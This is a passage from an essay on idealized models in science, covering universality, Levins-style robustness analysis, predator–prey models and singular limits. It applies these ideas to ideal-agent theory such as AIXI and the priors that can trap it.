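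The defence's reply to the first objection is that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to know why so many different systems behave alike, and neither the model nor the fluid explains the other. This reply works, but it means that the explanation comes from the coarse-graining argument and that the grid model explains nothing on its own. The reply to the third objection is that someone who doesn't know why the details are irrelevant can't tell whether the model's success is a coincidence, or how far to trust it in a new case. That is a good reply for anyone who wants to use the model, even if Lange is right about what counts as a complete explanation.

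The objection about shared features is harder to dismiss. The defence grants that the systems have features in common but denies that these explain their shared behavior. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, argues that such explanations do identify common properties and explain by doing so. Franklin similarly asks for the shared features and a demonstration that they are sufficient for the shared behavior. The dispute matters little for deciding whether to trust a model, because someone still has to supply that demonstration.

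Franklin shows that even in physics, much of the argument that details do not matter is missing. The version of renormalization that groups spins on a grid usually starts from one representative model per class, so it doesn't show that water and xenon flow to the same fixed point. Nobody can write down all the terms that distinguish the two fluids. A more abstract version, which treats the order as a smoothly varying field, does show that the critical exponents agree for any three-dimensional system whose order is described by one number at each point and whose energy stays the same when that number changes sign. Physicists still have to argue that a real fluid meets those conditions.

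Fluids don't meet the last condition exactly. Flipping every spin in an Ising magnet with no external field leaves its energy unchanged, but swapping liquid for vapour is not an exact symmetry. *Fluid-magnet universality* (1981) checked whether the most worrying extra term, which breaks the symmetry, could put fluids in a separate universality class. Within the approximation it used, the calculation found no fixed point of the kind this would require. So even in the standard example, researchers had to check a specific difference before they could call it irrelevant.

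### Sons and daughters

An idealization can also be safe to use when its false assumption affects the result, as long as someone knows by how much. Evolutionary biology has an unusually clear example.

In 1930 Ronald Fisher explained why most animals invest about equally in sons and daughters. Every child has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more children than the average female, and parents who produce extra sons get more grandchildren. The reverse is true if females are scarce. Selection stops favouring one sex over the other only when parents invest equally in both. The argument assumes that animals mate across the whole population, so one mother's sons barely compete with one another for mates.

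In 1967 William Hamilton considered species in which they do compete. In some parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in the same place, their offspring mate there, and the mated daughters fly off. Suppose there are n mothers with equally large broods, and that a son costs as much as a daughter. One mother produces a proportion s of sons and the others produce r. Her success W, per child, is the number of daughters she has plus the number of females her sons mate with:

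$$W(s) = (1-s) + \frac{s}{s+(n-1)r}\,\bigl[n - s - (n-1)r\bigr] = 1 - 2s + \frac{ns}{s+(n-1)r}$$

The fraction is her sons' share of all the males, and the square bracket counts all the females. When n is very large, W is close to 1 − 2s + s/r. Extra sons then raise W if r is below one half and lower it if r is above, which is Fisher's argument. When n is small, her extra sons mostly take matings from their own brothers. For example, if there are two mothers and half of each one's offspring are sons, W is 1 for both. If one mother switches to a quarter sons, her W rises to about 1.17.

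The stable proportion is the value of r from which no mother gains by departing. Setting the derivative of W to zero at s = r gives

$$r^* = \frac{n-1}{2n} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2n}$$

| Founding mothers n | Stable proportion of sons | Error in Fisher's one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Fisher's answer is off by 1/(2n), so a biologist who can count the founding mothers can predict the error. For large n the answer degrades gracefully, with 1/n in the role of the coefficient of friction in the block example. With a single founder the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters, and Fisher's prediction of equal investment fails completely.

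Hamilton's formula is also idealized. Male wasps develop from unfertilized eggs, which in an inbred population makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons. Accounting for this changes the proportion to (n−1)(2n−1)/(n(4n−1)), which is 0.21 instead of 0.25 for two mothers and 0.44 instead of 0.45 for ten. This second correction is much smaller than the first.

### Models that are wrong throughout

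The sex-ratio argument is an optimality model, which predicts a trait from what selection would favour under given constraints. Collin Rice, Batterman's co-author, argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that nobody can divide such models into a true part that explains the trait and a harmless false part.

One of Rice's examples is the eider, a sea duck that dives for mussels in the Arctic winter. Each dive gains the most energy when the current is slack, in the middle of the feeding period, yet the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end. Joel Heath and colleagues modelled a 372-minute tidal cycle. In each minute a model duck could dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice, depending on how full its stomach was and how much energy it had stored. The model that maximized total energy gain over the cycle matched the real ducks better than models that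 considered only the time available or only the energy gained per dive. Digestion takes time, so a duck that waits for the best current loses feeding time it can't make up.

To get from the best schedule to an evolutionary explanation, biologists usually assume an infinite population, offspring exactly like their parents, selection pressures that never change, and fitness that depends only on energy. Rice points out that these assumptions misdescribe selection itself, the cause the model is supposed to get right. For example, chance has no effect in an infinite population, so selection in the model always produces the same result. The mathematics also depends on the assumptions, so a modeller can't delete them and keep the prediction.

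Ideal agent models fit this description well. They assume unlimited computation, which misrepresents how real agents decide. Deciding is what these models are about, so a theorist can't dismiss the assumption as distorting only something minor.

But the sex-ratio case shows that Rice's conclusion doesn't rule out checking assumptions one at a time. Hamilton's model also assumes exact inheritance and leaves out chance, but he changed one assumption, about who mates with whom, and saw how one prediction changed. A biologist can know how a particular result depends on a particular false assumption even when the model misrepresents selection throughout.

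Rice justifies distorted models by appealing to universality, in a broader sense than physicists use. On this view, a model can explain a real system if both belong to a class whose members show the same large-scale pattern for different reasons. Rice allows this class to contain just one model and one real system. Saying that the two belong to the same class then comes close to repeating that the model reproduces the system's behavior. In the eider case, the evidence is the model's match with observed diving, since there is no coarse-graining calculation for the ducks.

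Rice (2022), in *Leveraging Distortions*, adds that whether a model belongs to a class depends on the pattern being studied. Suppose one model predicts lifetime income from a person's years of education, and another also counts the parents' education. The two models probably belong to the same class for a pattern that parents' education hardly affects, but the simpler model falls outside it for a pattern that depends on parents' education. We need data to tell which case applies. A claim that details don't matter is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which pattern they don't affect.

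### What agents would need

A theorist who wanted to argue about agents as Batterman argues about fluids would need to define a class of systems, find a transformation that removes details, and show that it gives the same result for differently built agents.

Anything that takes in observations and produces actions has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. Mathematicians can therefore compare AIXI, a chess program and a chatbot within one space of policies. That space provides part of the definition of a class, but it also includes thermostats. In physics, the number of dimensions and the kind of order determine which class a material belongs to, so physicists can classify it before measuring its exponents. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of that sort for separating the systems that should behave like ideal agents from the rest.

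The utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern offers something like a transformation that discards how an agent works and keeps only its preferences between gambles. A brain and a computer with the same consistent preferences therefore get the same utility function, apart from the choice of scale. However, the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already consistent. Coarse-graining evened out the chain with alternating links, but the theorem does not make circular preferences consistent.

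Some economic models do remove details from groups of agents. Rice mentions models that replace all the consumers in an economy with one big consumer, and others that treat market crashes as critical phenomena and study them with renormalization. These models describe how the group behaves. If the pattern of a crash is universal, it hardly depends on how any single trader makes decisions, so we can't infer from it whether a single trader resembles an ideal agent.

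AIXI shows convergence for prediction but not always for action. The theory leaves open which universal computer U to use in AIXI's formula. Translating programs from one computer's language to another's adds at most a fixed number of bits, and with enough data from a computable environment, predictors that use different computers all approach the correct probabilities. But the choice of U can affect AIXI's actions forever. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a badly chosen U, AIXI can get stuck following almost any policy that keeps earning some reward. Such a U gives great weight to environments in which departing from that policy ends all future reward, so AIXI never departs from it and never discovers that the danger isn't real.

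None of this shows that trained systems converge on ideal behavior. Evolution, markets or training might push differently built systems toward similar behavior, but each of these claims would need its own evidence.

Researchers could look for a pattern before they have a theory. Edward Guggenheim plotted eight fluids on one curve in 1945, about a quarter of a century before the renormalization group explained why they fit. More recently, scientists found that the outlines of meltwater ponds on Arctic sea ice change from simple to highly convoluted at an area of about 100 square metres, a pattern that held across hundreds of thousands of observed and modelled ponds. The equivalent for AI would be a regularity in how systems choose that appears across different designs and training, and that the ideal model also predicts.

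Hamilton's approach requires less than this. It needs one conclusion, one false assumption and a measurable quantity that connects them. For an AI system, that quantity might be how often the system misranks two options or how many steps ahead it plans. With a formula relating either quantity to a specific conclusion about ideal agents, researchers could judge how far to trust that conclusion, even if no universality class for agents exists.

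## Robustness analysis in biology and its limits

Hamilton could calculate the error in Fisher's sex ratio because he had a formula linking the ratio to the number of founding mothers. Most models have no such formula, so biologists often turn to robustness analysis, the search for conclusions shared by models with different false assumptions.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave robustness analysis its slogan. He first imagined a faithful model of several species living together. It might take 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and the answer would have been too complicated for us to understand. Modellers therefore simplify, which Levins described as trading off generality, realism and precision. Many fishery biologists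 gave up generality to make testable predictions about particular stocks. Physicists who moved into ecology gave up realism, hoping that, as in frictionless mechanics, small departures from the truth would make small differences to the conclusions. Levins gave up precision and settled for qualitative claims.

Even qualitative claims can depend on how a modeller simplifies. Levins therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that when their results agree, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that the shared result is less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

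Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. One model had two habitats, and another had a continuous range of habitats and a fixed total of fitness to spread across them. Both assumed that populations move towards the best available arrangement, and both ignored genetics, so their agreement could not show that the claim would hold once genetics was included. Levins added a third model with one gene in two versions, in which the rules of inheritance limit the populations that can exist, and it supported the same conclusion.

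He also gave an example of a fragile result, the claim that a higher growth rate r leads to a smaller average population. Suppose a population x has a ceiling K, and predators from outside the model remove a share p of it per year:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right) - px, \qquad\text{so it settles at}\qquad \hat{x} = K\left(1-\frac{p}{r}\right)$$

With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, increasing r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800, so adding one term to the model reverses the claim.

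### Can false models support a true conclusion?

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out their argument. If a modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. If the modeller knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. For example, models of a wooden block, an iron block and a hockey puck on a frictionless plane all predict that the object slides forever, but real surfaces have friction.

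Orzack and Sober also found it unclear what would make models independent. Two witnesses who agree are convincing if they had no chance to confer, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Agreement between models built by the same people from the same textbook equations is less convincing, because the models could share a mistake.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that they had analysed the wrong argument. His models have a common core C, which the biologist believes or wants to test, and each adds its own convenient assumptions V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result R when combined with any of these additions, then

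$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee V_3 \vee \cdots) \Rightarrow R$$

If the additions cover every possibility, the core C implies the result R by itself. Biologists use evidence to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

When the list of models is complete, this is the case that Orzack and Sober had already accepted, because if the core is true, one of the models must be true as well. The disagreement is about incomplete lists, which are the only kind biologists have. Levins thought that a wide enough range of additions to the core, C, justified saying that C usually implies R. That inference is inductive, and its strength depends on the range of additions. Harris points out in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that philosophers still disagree about whether it counts as confirmation.

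Weisberg tried to settle the matter by saying exactly what robustness analysis produces. The modeller looks for a property that a varied group of models share, finds the common structure that produces it, and interprets that structure as a claim about real things. The modeller then tests what breaks the link between the structure and the property. The result is a conditional statement: other things being equal, if a system has this structure, it will have this property. Support for the statement comes from earlier evidence that this sort of mathematics can represent this sort of system, not from agreement among the models. To apply the statement to a particular lake or forest, someone must also show that the structure is present there and that nothing overrides it.

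### Poison, predators and prey

Weisberg's example began with fish. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic declined, and the share of predators in the catch rose. It fell again when fishing resumed. (The figures were controversial, and Egon Pearson disputed them in 1927.) The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the shift with equations that Alfred Lotka had also studied. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators,

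$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP$$

Prey multiply at rate r, and predators die at rate m. The constant a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b measures how many new predators each captured animal supports. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the equilibrium:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{r}{a}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{m}{ab}, \qquad \frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{V}} = \frac{rb}{m}$$

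The populations circle the equilibrium forever, as plentiful prey feed more predators, which then eat the prey down and starve. Their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the first equation by V gives the prey's per-capita growth rate, r − aP. The prey return to their starting number after each cycle, so this rate must average zero and P must average r/a. The same argument applied to the second equation gives an average of m/(ab) for V.

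A poison that kills both species lowers r and raises m. The average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises, so the ratio of predators to prey, rb/m, falls. This is the Volterra principle, and fishing with nets that catch both species has the same effect. If r = 1 and m = 0.5 per year, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators on average. A poison that kills each species at a rate of 0.2 per year changes the averages to 700 prey and 80 predators.

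A poison that kills both predators and prey can raise the average number of prey, because that number depends on the predators' death rate and not on the prey's own. The University of Amsterdam's *Pesticides do not reduce arthropod pest densities when natural enemies are present* (2021) describes the same danger on farms, where spraying can leave more pests over several generations than not spraying, even when the chemical harms the pests' natural enemies less than it harms the pests.

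One obvious fault in Volterra's equations is that prey without predators would multiply forever. Weisberg corrects it by giving the prey a ceiling K, so that crowding slows their growth:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV\left(1 - \frac{V}{K}\right) - aVP, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{m}{ab}, \qquad \hat{P} = \frac{r}{a}\left(1 - \frac{m}{abK}\right)$$

The predators' equation stays the same. The swings now die away, and the populations settle at the equilibrium. The size of small swings is proportional to exp(−rV̂t/2K), which gives the last column of this table.

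| Prey ceiling K | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after | Predators per 100 prey | Time for swings to halve, before poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500, 700 | 100, 80 | 20, 11.4 | They never shrink |
| 100,000 | 500, 700 | 99.5, 79.4 | 19.9, 11.3 | About 280 years |
| 2,000 | 500, 700 | 75, 52 | 15, 7.4 | About 5.5 years |

Adding a population ceiling of 100,000 to the Lotka–Volterra model hardly affects a population of 500, and it changes the effect of the poison by less than 1%. Yet any ceiling, however high, makes the model's otherwise endless cycles fade. Because the same small correction barely changes one conclusion but reverses another, it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is robust. Mathematicians say that the model lacks structural stability, because a small change in its equations alters its pattern of behavior. Some chaotic models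 share this weakness.

### What to vary

In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it holds when the model's parameter values change. The Volterra principle meets this condition because the ratio rb/m falls whatever positive values the constants start from. A result has structural robustness if it holds when causes such as crowding are added to or removed from the model, and representational robustness if it holds in a different mathematical framework. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the equations with partly random simulations of individual animals, and the principle still held.

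Passing the easiest of these tests is little evidence that a model would pass the others. A modeller could try a million values of r, a, b and m in Volterra's original equations and find endless cycles every time, because none of those parameters represents crowding.

Structural checks can also be narrower than they look. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, shows that the equation models in Weisberg's article are special cases of one general model. It lets the growth of each prey animal be r f(V), where f depends on how many prey there are, and the catch of each predator be p(V). In suitable units, the equilibrium satisfies

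$$p(\hat{V}) = m, \qquad \frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{V}} = \frac{r f(\hat{V})}{p(\hat{V})}$$

Suppose that predators catch more when prey are more common, and that crowding never helps prey grow. When poison raises the predators' death rate m, the number of prey must rise until the catch offsets the extra deaths. Each predator's catch p is then larger, and the crowding factor f in prey growth is no larger. The poison also lowers the prey's growth rate r, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. Räz concludes that Weisberg's models were not really independent. This supports Orzack and Sober's worry about independence, but the proof is more useful than the agreement among models that it replaces, because it covers infinitely many models and identifies the assumptions that matter.

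It also shows where to look for failures. If prey are so sparse that they have trouble finding mates, an increase in their number could raise their per-capita growth rate, and poison might then raise the ratio. Räz says this can happen even at a stable equilibrium. But his own stability condition implies that a small dose of poison there always lowers the ratio, so only a larger dose could raise it.

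The exact wording of the conclusion also matters. Weisberg states the principle as a fall in the number of predators, whereas Räz proves a fall in their number relative to prey. *The hydra effect in predator-prey models* is named after the finding that a population can grow when its death rate rises.

Such effects typically occur in this family of models when the populations keep cycling, although biologists have almost no evidence of them in nature. Cycling also weakens one of Weisberg's own checks, in which he limited how much each predator can eat. The resulting model can cycle indefinitely. As Räz notes, its equilibrium then need not equal the average population sizes, so a proof about the equilibrium may not hold for those averages.

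### A checklist for agent models

The Volterra case suggests a procedure for theorists who work with ideal agents:

1. State the conclusion exactly, including the quantity it concerns and the period it covers.
2. List the assumptions, especially those that every version of the model shares.
3. Vary each assumption alone, and then vary them together.
4. Record where the conclusion changes sign.

Varying assumptions together can reveal behavior that varying each one separately would miss. In the predator–prey model, adding crowding alone makes the population swings die away, and adding a limit on how much each predator eats alone makes them grow. With both, the populations can settle into a steady cycle.

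The delivery robot is a small example. Without traffic bulletins, it takes the bridge and averages 19 minutes, compared with 20 by the long road. Robustness analysis can test the conclusion that access to free bulletins never makes the robot slower on average. The model assumes, among other things, that the robot interprets the bulletins perfectly, that it thinks instantly, and that other drivers don't react to the same news.

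An ideal robot takes the long road after a bulletin that the bridge is closed, which happens on 31% of trips, and otherwise takes the bridge. Its average falls to 14.9 minutes. Now suppose that checking for a bulletin takes c minutes, and that on a share e of trips the robot gets the news backwards and picks the wrong road. Getting it backwards every time would give an average of 24.1 minutes, so the time saved is

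$$19 - \left[14.9 + (24.1 - 14.9)e + c\right] = 4.1 - 9.2e - c$$

| Robot | Average trip (minutes) | Time saved (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 14.9 | 4.1 |
| Takes 2.5 minutes to check | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Gets the news backwards on 20% of trips | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| Both faults | 19.2 | −0.2 |

With either fault alone, the bulletins still help the robot, but with both it would do better without them. A theorist who tested the assumptions one at a time would have missed this reversal. The formula also gives the full boundary at which the conclusion reverses, 9.2e + c = 4.1. Theorists could draw the same kind of boundary for the off-switch game, a model of when a machine lets a person turn it off.

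Finding that a result isn't robust is also useful, as Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen stress. Here, an engineer learns from the failed check which combinations of delay and error to avoid.

### When every model is a maximizer

Suppose a theorist builds a hundred versions of the robot, with different maps, delays and error rates. Each robot knows its own faults and decides in advance, without using any time or resources, whether to use the bulletins. Access to the bulletins never slows any of the robots down, because a robot that would lose time by using them ignores them. The theorist might report that the conclusion is robust to slow thinking and misread news.

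But all hundred versions agree because they all assume that the robot picks whichever policy has the higher expected utility. The robot in the last row of the table checks the bulletins out of habit, so it does not belong to this family, and it loses time. In Levins's notation, maximization is part of the core C. Varying the additions can show that maximizers have a property whatever their other features, but it can't show what happens to an agent that doesn't maximize.

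Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, warn that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models. On Räz's reading, their main lesson is that the analysis is only as credible as the family of models the modeller draws on. For ideal agents, that means including at least one model that drops maximization, such as one whose agent follows fixed habits or copies what worked before. Levins did something similar when he added genes to a set of models that had assumed populations move towards an optimum.

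Theorists could also change the framework, as Weisberg and Reisman did with their simulated animals, by training neural networks on the same task and measuring what the networks choose. If the conclusion still holds, maximization may not be what produces it, and theorists can look for a weaker assumption that does. If it fails, the theorem is still true of maximizers, but anyone who wants to apply it to a trained system needs separate evidence that the system is close enough to a maximizer.

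## Why some limiting cases mislead about systems near the limit

Evidence that a system is close to a maximizer helps only if systems close to the ideal behave like the ideal. They often do, but some idealizations involve a singular limit, where behavior differs in kind from behavior arbitrarily close to the limit. For example, a frictionless block slides forever on a level plane, but even slight friction eventually stops it.

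### A root that disappears

A quadratic equation shows how this can happen:

$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

At ε = 0.01, the roots of εx² + x − 1 = 0 are about 0.990 and −100.99. Setting ε to zero leaves x − 1 = 0, whose only root is 1. That approximates 0.990 well, but the simplified equation has no root near −100.99. A smaller ε doesn't help, because the negative root diverges as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.0001, the roots are about 0.9999 and −10,001.

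In a regular limit, every solution approaches a solution of the simplified problem. For example, the roots of x² + εx − 1 = 0 are about 0.995 and −1.005 at ε = 0.01, and 1 and −1 at ε = 0. The singular case differs because ε multiplies the highest power of x, which determines how many roots there are. However small ε is, the term εx² is not small when x is around −1/ε.

A change of scale recovers the lost root. Substituting x = y/ε turns the equation into y² + y − ε = 0, which has a regular limit. At ε = 0 its roots are 0 and −1, and y = −1 corresponds to x = −1/ε. For ε = 0.01 this gives x = −100, which is within 1% of the exact root.

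### Zero viscosity and zero drag

In the mid-eighteenth century, Jean le Rond d'Alembert calculated that a body in a steady stream of fluid with no viscosity (internal friction) experiences no drag. In his calculation, the fluid parts in front of the body and closes up behind it, and the pressure on the back cancels the pressure on the front. The result was badly wrong for air and water, even though they have so little viscosity that it should have been nearly right. This mismatch became known as d'Alembert's paradox.

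Engineers express the importance of viscosity through the Reynolds number Re, and the drag force F through a drag coefficient C:

$$Re = \frac{UL}{\nu}, \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, U^2 A\, C$$

Here U is the speed of the stream, L the width of the body, ν the viscosity, ρ the fluid's density and A the area facing the stream. As viscosity goes to zero, Re goes to infinity. For a smooth sphere, C stays between about 0.4 and 0.5 as Re rises from 1,000 to 200,000, so dividing the viscosity by 200 hardly changes the drag. At higher Re, the flow near the surface becomes turbulent and C drops to about 0.1, but it does not continue down to zero.

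Ludwig Prandtl explained this in 1904. Fluid that touches a solid surface sticks to it, so its speed there is zero. Viscosity multiplies the highest derivative in the equations of flow, much as ε multiplies the highest power of x, so removing viscosity removes that derivative, and the equations can no longer meet this condition. With a little viscosity, the speed rises from zero to the stream's speed inside a thin boundary layer. The layer's thickness is roughly L/√Re, or 1% of the body's width when Re is 10,000 and 0.1% when Re is a million. The speed changes so steeply inside the layer that even a tiny viscosity matters there. Friction slows the fluid in the layer until it can no longer follow the back of the sphere. The stream then breaks away and leaves a low-pressure wake, which causes most of the drag.

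The theory without viscosity works well outside the boundary layer and the wake. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, add that it also describes the lift on a wing, even though aeroplanes couldn't fly without the viscosity that starts the air circulating around the wings.

The failure also depends on the shape of the body. A thin plate edge-on to the stream leaves almost no wake, and its drag coefficient is about 1.33/√Re as long as the flow in its boundary layer stays smooth. Cutting the viscosity to a hundredth therefore cuts the drag to a tenth. When viscosity is low, the zero-drag prediction is nearly right for the plate but wrong for the sphere.

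### The limit of a property and the property of a limit

Norton's distinction between approximation and idealization helps locate the mistake. Given a sequence of systems, we can follow one property along the sequence and find its limit. We can also imagine a new system at the end of the sequence and ask what value the property has there. Norton uses simple shapes to show that the two values can differ.

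Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction produces an ellipsoid that extends a distance a on either side of its centre. Its volume is 4πa/3, and as a grows its surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limiting shape is an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. The ratios differ because the ellipsoid tapers over its whole length, however long it gets, while the cylinder doesn't taper. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid therefore gives a result about 15% too low, and lengthening the ellipsoid doesn't improve the estimate.

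| Sequence | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Limit of the ratio | Ratio of the limit system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder of radius 1 with rounded ends, growing longer | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Ellipsoid, growing longer | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Sphere, growing in every direction | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | No such system |

There is no infinite sphere because all its points would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and space has no such points. The limit of zero is still a good approximation for large spheres. Norton therefore advises keeping the limiting value as an inexact description of the real systems and being wary of the imaginary system. We can always discard an imaginary system and keep its value, but some limiting values don't correspond to any possible system.

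Physicists often use a limit with the same gap. When heat Q passes from a body at temperature T₁ to a cooler one at T₂, it creates an entropy of Q/T₂ − Q/T₁. Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, gives an example in which 100 units of heat pass between bodies at temperatures 10 and 9, creating 1.11 units of entropy. With a temperature difference of 0.01, the transfer takes a hundred times as long and creates only 0.01 units. In the limit, the temperature difference and the entropy created are both zero, but the heat passed is still 100. Textbooks attribute all three values to a "reversible process". No process could have them, because no heat flows between bodies at the same temperature, but they describe slow transfers very well.

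An infinite system can be mathematically well defined and still behave differently from the finite systems it idealizes. Norton's example is a row of masses joined by springs. Every finite row conserves energy, and its present state determines its future. But an infinite row can stay at rest for any length of time and then start moving by itself, as a disturbance arrives from infinitely far away.

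### Whether science needs infinite systems

Some philosophers think that science can't do without infinite systems. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues describe the argument from boiling in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*. A kettle contains finitely many molecules, but in the standard theory a phase transition, such as the sharp transition between liquid and vapour, "requires an infinite system", as Kadanoff wrote. Batterman concludes that we can't explain what happens in the kettle without the infinite limit. Norton, Butterfield and others disagree. Norton argues that even the renormalization group relies on limiting values and never needs an infinite system.

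Suppose each voter independently favours a proposal with probability p, and the majority decides. With infinitely many voters, the proposal's chance of passing jumps from 0 to 1 as p passes one half, but with any finite number it rises continuously. At p = 0.51, the proposal passes about 58% of the time with 101 voters and about 98% of the time with 10,001. The jump is an excellent approximation for a large electorate of n voters, except when p is within about 1/√n of one half.

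I think this favours Norton's side on when to trust a model. The finite calculation shows why the jump is a good description and where it stops being one, while the infinite electorate shows neither. Batterman may still be right that people wouldn't recognize boiling and freezing as distinct phenomena without the infinite case, but that is a claim about understanding, and it doesn't justify attributing every property of the infinite system to the kettle.

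### AIXI at the end of a sequence

AIXI, the ideal agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity, is the limit of a sequence of computable agents. Only some of its properties are limits of the properties of those agents.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, on a scale from 0 to 1, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to that limit. The proof uses a lookup table that lists AIXI's action after every possible history of up to k steps. After that, the agent may do anything. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, everything after 459 steps makes up less than 1% of the total, so a table covering those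 steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI. But even with only two possible observations per step, the table would need more than 10¹³⁸ entries. The proof shows that the table exists, but not how to fill it in.

AIXI is not computable, although every agent in this sequence is. This difference matters when an agent has to reason about others like itself. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI's behavior, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. A Bayesian learner must give the true hypothesis some probability at the start, which game theorists call a grain of truth, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. Two AIXIs playing a game would not meet this requirement, since each would have ruled out the other in advance.

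*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. If we add agent A's policy to agent B's list of hypotheses, B's beliefs change, so B's best policy may change to one missing from A's list. Adding that policy to A's list may then change A's behavior, and so on. A solution needs a list that already includes the policies of the agents that use it.

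Computable agents have a milder version of this problem. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, considers programs up to l bits long and lets each run for time t per cycle, so it needs about t × 2ˡ per cycle. With 20 bits and one second per program, that is about 12 days, which makes AIXItl far too slow to be one of the programs it considers. But a variant with larger limits could include AIXItl, whereas no computable hypothesis, however large, could include AIXI.

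AIXI's inability to represent physical damage to itself has a different source, the clean boundary between agent and world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. Leike and Hutter allow environments that stop producing observations, and they mention death as one way to read this. So AIXI can represent a switch that cuts off its observations and rewards, but not a switch or a falling anvil that alters how it chooses. Giving AIXItl more time and longer programs doesn't help, because it has the same boundary.

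A real agent has to predict its own later choices with limited computation, deal with other agents that predict it, and allow for damage to the machinery it thinks with. AIXI faces none of these problems, so a theorem about AIXI doesn't show how a capable agent would handle them.

### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen universal computer can trap AIXI in almost any policy that keeps earning some reward. The computer determines which environments count as simple, and so fixes AIXI's prior, its beliefs before it sees any evidence.

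Let ξ be an ordinary simplicity-weighted mixture of environments and π any computable policy. Now define an environment ν that imitates ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and pays zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. For a small number δ they mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so the evidence never shifts belief between them and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.05, that is about 95%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so AIXI expects departing from π to be worth at most 0.048. If π earns 0.1 per step, AIXI sticks to it, even if some other policy would earn 1 per step.

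In a game of guessing the next bit of a sequence, for example, the policy π might guess only every third bit correctly. AIXI would then score one third, while someone tossing a coin would score one half. Yet the computer behind this prior is not very exotic, since programs for the ordinary computer need only five extra bits to run on it.

If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, another prior makes it indifferent between all actions by scrambling their effects. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

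It is hard to dismiss such a prior as one nobody would choose. Leike and Hutter agree that these computers are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily they simulate one another and found that no stable ranking exists. Requiring a short translation to some reference computer doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference computer. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

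The result also has limits. An agent that cares only about the next reward can't be deterred by a threat about the future, and AIXI with that horizon learns to guess bits. Bayesian agents also do well when no mistake is permanent and they keep extending their planning horizon. More generally, deliberate exploration can free an agent from a dogmatic prior, but the exploring agent BayesExp must try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet its formal standard of optimality by falling into a trap, since every policy is optimal once the agent's actions make no difference.

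Anyone who argues from AIXI to the behavior of powerful AI therefore has to state which prior they are assuming, because even a perfect reasoner can end up doing nothing if its prior is dogmatic.

### Putting the agent back into its world

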